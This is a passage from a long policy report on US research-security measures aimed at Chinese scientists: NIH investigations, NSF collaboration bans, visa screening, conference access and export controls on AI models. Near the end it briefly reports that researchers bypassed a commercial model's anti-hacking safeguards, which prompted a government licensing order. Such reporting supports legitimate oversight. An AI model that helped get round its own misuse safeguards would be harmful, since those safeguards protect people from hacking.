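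From late 2018, NIH emailed about 100 institutions asking them to investigate faculty members, most often over claims that a researcher was using part of a grant for undisclosed work in China, according to Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023). NIH writes to the university because it is the legal recipient of the grant and answers for how its staff spend it. An investigation may therefore end with the university correcting its records, repaying money, or barring the scientist from applying for grants or dismissing them. Hou's *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* describes universities that quietly let people go and refunded the agency.

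Lauer said that universities made the decisions about jobs and that NIH took no view on them. That is formally correct, but a university that wants to keep a scientist must also satisfy an agency that may fund much of its medical research, and losing one professor is easier than arguing. The professor has only the protections in an employment contract and the university's rules. No jury hears the case, and nobody has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. The Intercept (2021) reported that when Baylor, in Texas, dismissed several scientists, it cited possible problems with grant compliance among other concerns.

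Some researchers left the United States. Weihong Tan, a University of Florida chemist who also worked in China through the Thousand Talents Plan, moved back there after an inquiry into non-disclosure and helped develop a fast coronavirus test. Defense One's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China* (2020) pointed out that the plan had struggled to persuade leading scientists to return permanently, and that American investigations were now prompting such returns.

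### What happened to the scientists NIH asked about

By March 2025, NIH had received allegations about 667 scientists and had contacted institutions in 263 cases, according to *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025). The agency's next summary (NIH, 2026) puts the number of cases at about 273. A case can have more than one of the outcomes below.

| Outcome by June 2026 | Cases | Share |
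|---|---|---|
| NIH no longer uses the scientist to review grant proposals | 214 | 78.4% |
| Scientist removed from NIH grants | 179 | 65.6% |
| Scientist dismissed or resigned | 122 | 44.7% |
| Institution excluded the scientist from grants | 57 | 20.9% |
| Review still open | 26 | 9.5% |
| Review found no violation | 10 | 3.7% |

Very few of these cases reached a criminal court. NIH's parent department, HHS, told Congress in February 2024 that the inquiries had led to three criminal convictions and two civil settlements over false claims for money (HHS, 2024). It did not say how many people prosecutors had charged, but the number must be higher than three because it would include people such as Qing Wang of the Cleveland Clinic, whose case the government dropped. About 40 scientists have lost or left their posts for every conviction the department reported.

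NIH recorded a serious violation in 236 cases. Scientists had not disclosed a foreign affiliation in 238 cases, a grant in 197 and a talent award in 140. These figures suggest that the agency had some grounds for its investigations, but they are its own findings, and they measure non-disclosure, which may or may not have harmed the United States. The cases are also not representative of scientists in general. HHS told Congress that fewer than 1% of the roughly 40,000 lead scientists NIH funds had any link to foreign interference concerns.

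In 2020 Lauer said that 93% of NIH's investigations involved undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, The Intercept reported. NIH has since tried to distance itself from the China Initiative, which began some months after its own campaign. But many NIH inquiries continued long after the Justice Department ended the programme. In mid-2024, 61 were still open, and NIH would not disclose how many it had begun since the start of 2023, according to JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger*.

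### From disclosure to prohibition

Under a disclosure system, an agency can still fund a project after learning that the applicant works with a Chinese university. NSF used to decide such cases one by one and could ask for changes to reduce the risk. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would stop doing this for a large group of institutions. Its letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, says that reducing the risk is no longer enough when the government has already put an organisation on a restricted list.

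The planned rule would bar anyone from using NSF money for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees. It would also bar a project's senior scientists from holding a post at a listed organisation or taking research support from one while the award lasts, even if that work is unrelated to the project. The senior scientists and their university would have to certify compliance when they apply.

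NSF's appendix draws on 12 government lists, by Ohio State University's count. RPI, a university in New York state, gives Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology as examples in its *General Research Security Requirements*. Both have long worked for China's defence industry. But the lists also include hundreds of leading universities, national laboratories and other bodies, and the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to an article in Science quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. Because the ban applies to whole institutions, it would cover a mathematician whose university also designs missiles. RPI tells its researchers to assume that writing a paper together from NSF-funded work counts as collaboration.

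NSF's reasons are that the government has already judged that these organisations' behaviour warrants restrictions, and that using the Pentagon's approach spares universities from following two sets of rules. The second reason has some force, since many universities take money from both NSF and the Pentagon. Tighter rules also have some Democratic support. At a hearing of the House committee on China in July, the Democrat Ro Khanna said that China's military must not be able to turn American research in quantum technology or sensitive AI into weapons, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

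The certification makes the rule easier to enforce. In *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*, the law firm Steptoe warns universities about the False Claims Act, a civil law against obtaining government money by deception. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, and it has to show only that its account is more likely than not and that the university acted at least recklessly. Anming Hu was acquitted partly because prosecutors could not prove that he understood the NASA rule. That defence would be much harder for a university that had signed a certificate about a named list of institutions.

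The ban is still a proposal. NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the wider grant guidance that contains it and published a revised draft on 28 October. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of biomedical societies, the new version ties the ban to named lists and protects open international conferences and exchanges, both of which FASEB had asked for. On 4 December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that research groups still warned it could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. According to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page, NSF has already begun to apply the restrictions in some of its reviews.

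Similar rules are already law at the Pentagon. Its "1286 list", named after a section of an older defence act, identifies foreign institutions that the department considers a danger to research. The defence authorisation act for 2025 barred the department from funding universities that collaborate with listed institutions on fundamental research, meaning research they intend to publish openly. It also ordered periodic checks of existing awards. The act for 2026 extended the restrictions and kept a bar on funding for individuals who receive support from a listed institution, according to a summary by AAU, the association of leading American research universities. ThePrint's *US’ new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities* reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit their partnerships linked to China.

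Congress has not applied such a ban to every agency. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined links to "hostile foreign entities", but negotiators left it out of the final 2026 defence act, AIP reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, tried again in May with the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act), which would cover work with listed organisations and with individuals associated with them.

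At the end of May, the White House budget office proposed a still broader rule. It cited NASA's bar on bilateral work with China as a model, but the rule would also cover multi-partner projects and many more countries, according to Zhang (2026) in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science warned that one Chinese member could force American scientists out of a consortium. Grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could be at risk. Exceptions would require a law or a political appointee's approval. Congress has blocked the rule for now, and NSF has removed language based on it from its own draft.

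Agencies can also restrict collaboration informally. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, June 2026) described reports that NIH was telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution. NASA had reportedly warned some grantees that papers with co-authors in China might break its rules. A researcher who hears this from a grants officer may have no published rule to challenge.

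The White House's August 2026 strategy supports the move to prohibition. It argues that some foreign governments use open research to avoid paying for their own, and gain military and economic strength at American expense. It proposes to bar "high-risk entities", including companies on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, from receiving money for fundamental research. It calls for automated checks of grant proposals, continuous monitoring of some projects, shared files across agencies and more counterintelligence support for research centres. It also promises a single set of disclosure forms, which would help honest applicants. Automated checks would find more mismatches, but would also produce more false alarms unless someone who understands academic affiliations reviews the results.

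The same document says the country wants to attract top foreign talent. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, contrasted this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent "undercuts American workers".

### Foreign researchers at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government laboratory for measurement science that also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Early in 2026, NIST managers began telling staff that researchers who were not US citizens could stay for three years at most, including time already spent there. Staff never saw the rule in writing. Reviews were to begin in March with people from six "high-risk" countries, including China, and finish with Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders, according to Physics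 Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Since a doctorate often takes five years or more, the cap would have affected graduate students most.

NIST had already limited after-hours access to its laboratories for all non-citizens, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026). House Science Committee Democrats complained in a letter (2026) that secrecy had left NIST's scientists and visitors "in the dark". A NIST spokesperson said the changes would keep the visitor programme useful to NIST and reduce risk to the country.

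Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that on 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, emailed staff that there was no explicit ban on researchers from any country and no mandatory time limit, but that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. Managers had not restored the original end dates of contracts they had already shortened, and the report mentions no change to the after-hours limits. The latest public account therefore describes no nationality ban or three-year cap, though some people have left because they do not trust that to last. The reports came from physics and quantum laboratories and do not describe any separate rule for the AI centre.

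The Energy Department's national laboratories, which received more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025, face similar pressure. The news agency IANS reports in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) that Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the department in June 2026 to curb that access, citing China's National Intelligence Law. The senators have also introduced a bill to limit access, the GATE Act.

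### Is there a second China Initiative?

Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now represents researchers under investigation, told an online panel on 23 June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of scientists with links to China. Some clients' homes had been searched and other clients had been stopped at the border, but most cases had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said the authorities had turned from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he described as less visible and more effective (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

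Public records confirm only part of this. Since President Trump's second term began, federal prosecutors have charged several Chinese researchers at American universities. One of them, Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University, spent four months in detention, accused of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing membership of the Chinese Communist Party. He pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026, and the government deported him. His case concerned undeclared biological material, so it does not show that prosecutors have resumed charging professors over grant forms. At the University of Michigan, the semiconductor researcher Wang Danhao died in March, shortly after federal agents questioned him. Seth's report does not establish that the questioning caused his death.

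Some members of Congress put a provision to revive the China Initiative by name into a spending bill for 2026. Congress removed it after 82 civil rights organisations objected.

The claim that investigations have risen rests on defence lawyers' accounts. Fisher is well placed to notice a rise, but people hire defence lawyers because they are under investigation, and a busier practice may partly reflect researchers calling a lawyer sooner. The shift to civil cases is more plausible. It predates this administration, since Olsen's 2022 tests for academic cases already allowed for civil penalties. Pence (2022), in *While China Initiative may have ended, foreign influence remains DOJ enforcement priority*, predicted that the Justice Department would pursue many of the same goals but be more careful about bringing criminal charges. NSF's new certifications would give the department more material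 for civil suits.

Officials defend the wider campaign with the argument in the White House strategy that foreign governments are trying to steal American research and exploit its openness. Samson's article includes no response from the Justice Department to the lawyers' specific claim. Critics in Congress question how well the administration is targeting its efforts. Greg Stanton, a Democrat on the House China committee, said the administration had dismantled federal offices that tracked foreign influence even as lawmakers were demanding more action against that influence.

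Reporters could start counting the original initiative's cases from an official web page, but a campaign of searches, border stops and civil inquiries leaves no such list. If most of the people involved never face charges, outsiders may be unable to tell whether investigators are catching more wrongdoing than they did in 2018 or repeating the same mistakes.

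## Visas, entry and travel

Security screening of a Chinese student with a place on an American doctoral programme in AI starts at a US consulate. The State Department decides whether to issue a visa and can cancel it at any time, while border officers decide whether to admit the student. These officials don't have to prove wrongdoing in court, and judges seldom review a refusal.

### From interview to arrival

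A student applies for an F-1 visa, and a visiting researcher usually applies for a J-1. A consular officer interviews the applicant and must then issue or refuse the visa. As the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains, the officer may conclude that the applicant has not shown an intention to leave when the visa runs out. This is the most common ground for refusal, and it is unrelated to espionage. Most Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates stay on to work, but an AI student who admits hoping to do the same gives the officer a reason to refuse.

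The figures below come from the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* and cover temporary visas for all nationalities in fiscal year 2024.

| Ground for refusal | Refusals recorded | Refusals overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant did not establish a right to a temporary visa | 3,010,544 | 11,910 |
| Application incomplete or still under review | 809,735 | 672,461 |
| A presidential proclamation bars the applicant's group | 1,102 | 48 |
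| Espionage, sabotage or technology transfer | 136 | 18 |

An applicant overcomes a refusal by supplying evidence or obtaining a waiver, sometimes in a later year than the refusal itself.

Extra security reviews are counted with incomplete applications, which makes them hard to see. An officer who has doubts cannot put a case on hold, so they record a refusal and send the application for "administrative processing". If the concern is technology transfer, agencies in Washington check the applicant's background and research plans, a procedure long known as Visas Mantis. The applicant sees only "refused" online. Caixin (2025), a Chinese business magazine, followed a student who went into this review after his interview in May 2025 and was still receiving requests in mid-July. Most of these applicants eventually get a visa, but a student who misses the start of term may lose a funded place. Most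 courts that have considered the question have let applicants sue over unreasonable delay, but applicants generally cannot challenge a final refusal.

A visa only lets the holder travel to a US airport and request entry. In August 2021 the Chinese government complained that officers in Houston had turned back three students with visas after finding photographs of military training on their phones, The World (2021) reported. Most Chinese universities require new students to complete a few weeks of military training, so the photographs are poor evidence of a link to the armed forces. However, this is Beijing's account, and the officers may have had other reasons for refusing entry.

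Screening continues after arrival. The State Department can revoke a visa at its discretion, which may make the holder deportable. In 2025, under a policy called "Catch and Revoke", the State Department worked with the Department of Homeland Security to monitor thousands of visa holders and reportedly cancelled thousands of student visas.

### Proclamation 10043

President Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on F or J visas for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked at or done research for a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military–civil fusion, or if such an organisation currently funds them. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent US residents, spouses of Americans, and anyone whose field would not contribute to military–civil fusion. The Secretary of State has sole discretion to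 decide who is covered.

The test depends on applicants' past affiliations, and officers need not find that they did any military work. The proclamation names neither the organisations nor the fields it covers. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) tried to identify both. They judged that the ban mainly reached 11 civilian universities on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot be sent controlled items without a licence. Seven of them, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which have long-standing ties to the arms industry. The other four are Sichuan University, Tianjin University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology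 of China, and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. China's own lists of military–civil fusion technologies were so broad that the researchers expected the ban to cover every science and engineering field, so the exemption was unlikely to help an AI student from one of these universities.

Applicants' accounts fit that reading. China Daily, a state newspaper, described visa interviews in 2021 that students called "instant denial". One man, named only as Xiao, was seeking a visa for a student's spouse, which does not permit full-time study or work. He said the officer printed the refusal as soon as Xiao named his university. If his account is right, the consulate went beyond the proclamation's text, which covers people coming to study or do research. AAU and 40 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing after hearing that officers were applying the ban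 very broadly and delaying research.

The available figures on the ban measure different things. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the ban's first four months. By July 2021 consulates had refused over 500 graduate students, according to Chinese state media cited in Caixin's *The Impact of U.S. Ban on Chinese Researchers on International Study Plans* (2021). FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says the ban kept out nearly 3,000 students. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated, with low confidence, that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering. Their estimate includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

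Recorded refusals are much lower. In 2024, consulates recorded 1,102 refusals under all presidential entry bans combined, across all nationalities, so Proclamation 10043 accounted for at most that many. Either the ban mostly deters people from applying, or consulates had come to apply it lightly.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025) argues that the Biden administration kept the visa ban but failed to enforce it. The committee asked six universities where their Chinese students had studied before, and found students from China's leading defence universities at all six. That is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that consulates ignored the ban, because some of these students may have arrived before it took effect in June 2020 and others may have qualified for an exemption.

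No president has ended the proclamation, so it still applies. The committee wants Congress to write it into law, and wants the government to refuse visas to applicants from 58 universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to run. The current ban falls mainly on defence universities and probably reaches a few of the 58 already, such as Sichuan and Tianjin. But the 58 also include Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which train many of China's best AI researchers, so the ban would grow to cover much of the country's elite AI education.

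### The 2025 announcement and what followed

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields", which he did not define. Days earlier the State Department had paused all new student visa interviews while it reviewed how it screened social media.

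The new plan used a different test from the 2020 ban, which was based mainly on an applicant's previous university. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, considered what "critical fields" might mean. A narrow reading would affect graduate students in programmes with clear defence uses, while using the government's full list of 18 critical technologies could cover nearly all of science and engineering. The party test is equally open to interpretation, since the party has around 100 million members and a "tie" could mean a parent's membership.

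Trump soon undercut the announcement. In June, after trade talks with Beijing, he said Chinese students could keep coming, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. Consulates had resumed interviews by then, but they now told student applicants to make their social media profiles public.

The government has since revoked a very large number of visas, though apparently not mainly from Chinese students. In August the State Department put the total since January 2025 at more than 175,000 across all nationalities, and attributed most of the revocations to criminal activity (Greene, 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*). By 20 October the total had passed 300,000 (CNA, 2026, *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas*). Neither figure shows how many Chinese researchers lost visas under Rubio's policy. In July, Republican congresswoman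 Anna Paulina Luna was still asking Rubio to cancel every Chinese student visa (Prokerala, *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas*), so the department had evidently not done so by then.

Two measures aimed at foreign students in general could matter more to AI laboratories. In July 2026 the administration issued a rule limiting student and exchange visitors to four years in the country before they must ask for more time, although many doctorates take five or six. Chen (2026) reported in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* that Beijing had hinted at retaliation. A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September before it took effect, and the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* told students that their status had not changed. The rule remained blocked in early December, according to People's Daily, the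 Communist Party's newspaper.

In October the administration proposed charging universities $70,000 for each graduate who starts work in the United States on a student visa, and $30,000 more for an extension. Few universities would pay that for a new master's graduate, so the fee would close the route many foreign AI students take to their first American job.

Chinese enrolment has fallen for six years in a row and is now 31.7% below its peak, but visa screening cannot explain most of the drop. Undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 exempts, are down 49.9% from their own peak, while graduate students are down only 16.8%, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). Cost, the pandemic and better universities in China probably contributed more to the decline, although a hostile political climate may also deter the parents of prospective undergraduates. The outlook for graduate schools has since worsened. In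 autumn 2026, American universities reported 15% fewer foreign graduate students of all nationalities than a year before. The number of new foreign students at all levels also fell by 15%, and universities cited visa applications and travel restrictions among the reasons, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026).

### Conferences

A researcher who travels to the US to present a paper normally uses a business visitor visa, which Proclamation 10043 does not cover. The application can still be refused on the ordinary grounds or delayed by administrative processing. A conference lasts a week, so a researcher whose visa arrives late misses it.

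NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference, added a second official site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly because some participants had trouble getting US visas. The visa problems affected many nationalities. Splitting the conference also separated people who would have met informally in San Diego.

Sanctions can exclude a paper even when its author doesn't need a visa. In May 2019 IEEE, the world's largest engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. It reversed the decision within days, after the department clarified the rules. NeurIPS made a similar mistake in March 2026, when it told authors that US law prevented it from serving sanctioned institutions and directed them to a government search tool that covered far more Chinese organisations than the law required it to exclude.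 After Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, the organisers apologised and narrowed the rule. In both cases cautious administrators went further than the government had asked, and Chinese researchers learned that their access to a leading venue could depend on how a lawyer interpreted a government list.

### China's own travel limits

Chinese officials also restrict AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as many in China believe happened when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at American request.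 Soon afterwards The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had to hand in their passports.

China's travel limits are informal, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people they cover. They seem to fall hardest on senior people at leading companies, while US rules weigh more on graduate students. When a Chinese researcher misses an American conference, the organiser may not know which government was responsible. A more generous US visa policy would bring back some Chinese students, but it would not remove China's limits on people such as DeepSeek's engineers.

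### Does screening stop the right people?

The security case for visa screening is that it can stop someone before they take a secret. Prosecutors can act only afterwards, when they cannot retrieve the secret from a laboratory in China, and they need stronger evidence than a consular officer does. The House committee adds that the main value of working in an American laboratory is access to what journals don't provide, such as raw data, failed experiments and an early look at new results. Universities told the committee that they rely on the State Department's visa decision to judge whether a student poses a security risk, so a risk missed at that stage may not be caught later.

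Those are good reasons to screen, but they don't show that a person's former university is a good test. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that some laboratories at unlisted universities do military work. They add that the Seven Sons are widely seen as elite universities, and it is unclear how much students consider military ties when they enrol. Graduates of the Seven Sons can also enter on work visas, which the ban does not appear to cover. The intelligence officer Xu Yanjun did use a student in Chicago, Ji Chaoqun, but he pursued jet-engine designs by luring a GE engineer to China, where US visa checks could not help. In 2021, prosecutors dropped charges against scientists accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. They cited an FBI report that such offences often had no connection to technology theft, which counts against a policy that treats the tie itself as the danger.

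The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* recommends judging the research project instead. This is better in principle, because the risk depends on what someone will work on, but it would be much harder to do. An officer with a few minutes per applicant can check a university's name but cannot assess a thesis on reinforcement learning.

Data on who stays give some idea of what the United States loses when it mistakenly refuses a visa. The Quincy Institute reports that 83% of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the country in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traced 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

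Zwetsloot and colleagues thought that about three-quarters of the students affected by the ban were heading for master's degrees. If the rest of their estimated 3,000 to 5,000 students a year would have stayed in the United States at the 83% rate, the country would lose roughly 600 to 1,000 long-term scientists a year across all fields. The true figure could be much lower, because recorded refusals are much lower than that estimate and graduates of defence universities may go home more often than others. There is no comparable estimate of the thefts that the ban prevented.

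High stay rates do not rule out a security risk, because one returning engineer can take a great deal of sensitive knowledge to China and someone who stays can still pass on secrets. The rates also cover only people who were admitted to the United States. The think tank MacroPolo classified researchers with the strongest NeurIPS papers by where they worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share in China rose from 11% to 28%. Much of that change reflects the growth of Chinese AI rather than American visa policy, but a Chinese student refused a US visa can now join a strong laboratory at home.

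## Export controls on knowledge and on AI models

Export controls limit what colleagues in an American laboratory may show or tell a Chinese researcher, even one with a visa to work there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main set of controls, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses.

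### How a conversation becomes an export

"Technology" in the EAR means information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item. The official wording in *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon office that reviews export licences, covers information in any form, including blueprints, manuals and spoken words. A "release" happens when a foreign person learns such technology, or sees a program's source code, through inspection or a spoken or written exchange. The law treats a release inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

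An engineer in Ohio needs a licence to show a Chinese doctoral student how to tune a controlled chip-making machine if sending written instructions to China would require one, even if the machine stays where it is.

For this purpose, the student's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. A green card can therefore remove the need for a licence even though the holder's knowledge and contacts have not changed.

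Most conversations need no licence, because an item can be subject to the EAR without requiring one, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the regulations, but BIS requires licences only for particular items, destinations, users or uses. It puts sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. The rest are classed as EAR99, and exporters can usually send them to China without a licence unless the recipient or intended use is restricted. The list has detailed entries for advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, but few for machine-learning methods, so a student who designs AI chips is much more likely to need a licence than one who trains language models.

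Showing source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, to a foreign colleague in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving them object code, the version a computer runs, is not. Lawyers returned to this distinction in 2026, when the government tried to control access to AI models.

The deemed-export rule relies heavily on the people in a conversation to recognise that a subject is controlled, know each other's citizenship and apply for a licence before they start talking. A chip company employs specialists to do this, but a professor with six students probably doesn't.

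### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most academic science outside the EAR. One covers published information, which is anything the public can get and pass on without restriction, for example from a library, a website or an open conference. Researchers may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it. A few items remain controlled even when published, including some encryption software and computer files for making guns.

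The fundamental research exclusion covers work that has not yet been published. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Technology and software that come from this research are not subject to the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Both companies and universities can use the exclusion.

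The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology used to produce them. If a chip company lends a university its confidential design manual, the students' paper may be exempt while the manual stays controlled. Equipment stays controlled too. A sponsor may check a draft for its own secrets or briefly delay publication to file a patent, but if the researchers let it veto publication, they lose the exclusion. They also lose it for any result they decide to keep private.

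Because of that last condition, a company that discovers a serious weakness in its AI model can post the details online without an export licence, but telling one trusted expert in Beijing in confidence is subject to the EAR and may need a licence. The exclusions protect open science well but offer little help to people who want to share dangerous findings carefully.

Universities sometimes apply the exclusion more narrowly than the government does. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for its research administrators, does not apply it to research done abroad or to collaborations with prohibited organisations. BIS says on its website that the licensing rules for blacklisted organisations cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research. Universities have reasons to be stricter, since a project that starts with open results can easily come to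 involve equipment or private code. But their researchers may then think that the law forbids work it allows.

### The Entity List

The blacklist in this BIS answer is the Entity List. Each entry states which items need a licence. For many Chinese organisations, every item subject to the EAR needs one, so even an ordinary laptop (classed as EAR99) requires a licence that BIS will probably refuse.

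In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of language models, to its Entity List, saying that the company's research advanced China's military modernisation. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, over AI work that US officials linked to the Chinese military. Both organisations disputed the decisions. They also take part in international work on AI safety. Zhipu signed the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and BAAI runs an annual conference at which prominent Western researchers have spoken.

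An American professor may still read BAAI's papers, talk to its staff at a conference and write a paper with them, provided that everything the professor contributes is published or fundamental research. Sending them a server or private software requires a licence. Americans can also download Zhipu's openly released models, because the list restricts exports and not imports. But the NSF's proposed ban on working with listed organisations would stop researchers from using its grants even for an open joint paper, so they could lose funding over a collaboration that export rules allow.

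The list doesn't stop a laboratory from learning what Americans publish, and Zhipu has continued to release models. It works better against purchases of chips and equipment, because a seller can check the buyer's name. S&P Global (2026) reports that when the head of BIS testified to Congress in July 2026, the bureau had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which by CSIS's count was the longest gap since 2008.

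### The 2025 rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was the first attempt to control AI models themselves. It created a control-list entry, 4E091, for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are calculations such as additions and multiplications. According to *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the count includes later rounds of training, and exporters would need a licence for every foreign destination.

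Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. This is consistent with the EAR, which treats weights that anyone can download as published. It also meant that a developer could avoid the control by releasing a model's weights to everyone, including the Chinese military.

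BIS extended the rule to some weights produced abroad, if the data centre that trained the model used controlled American chips. Fine-tuning or compressing a covered model did not remove it from control. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they rented computers for training to a foreign customer who exported covered weights without a licence. According to the National Law Review, BIS had earlier acknowledged that its chip rules did not cover rented computing, and worried that Chinese developers would rent computers to get around them.

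The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that officials had been told not to enforce it in the meantime. But BIS did not remove the text, and the entry's provisions on foreign-made weights were still in the official regulations in April 2026.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS could do this by press release. In a decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the law that lets Congress review and overturn regulations. BIS had not submitted the instruction to Congress, according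 to the law firm Pillsbury.

Developers of the largest closed models are thus still formally subject to a licence requirement that the government has promised not to enforce. A later administration could withdraw that promise much faster than it could write a new rule. The 2025 rule was complex, but companies could at least tell in advance which models it covered.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

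On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad, transfer it within a foreign country or release it to a foreign person in the United States. BIS had previously sent is-informed letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

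The licence requirement applied to Britons and Canadians as well as to Chinese citizens, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that one narrow weakness should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since no developer can make a model completely resistant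 to such techniques. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Anthropic already did not offer its models in China, so the only Chinese users the order could cut off were those evading that restriction, and most of the people who lost access were not Chinese.

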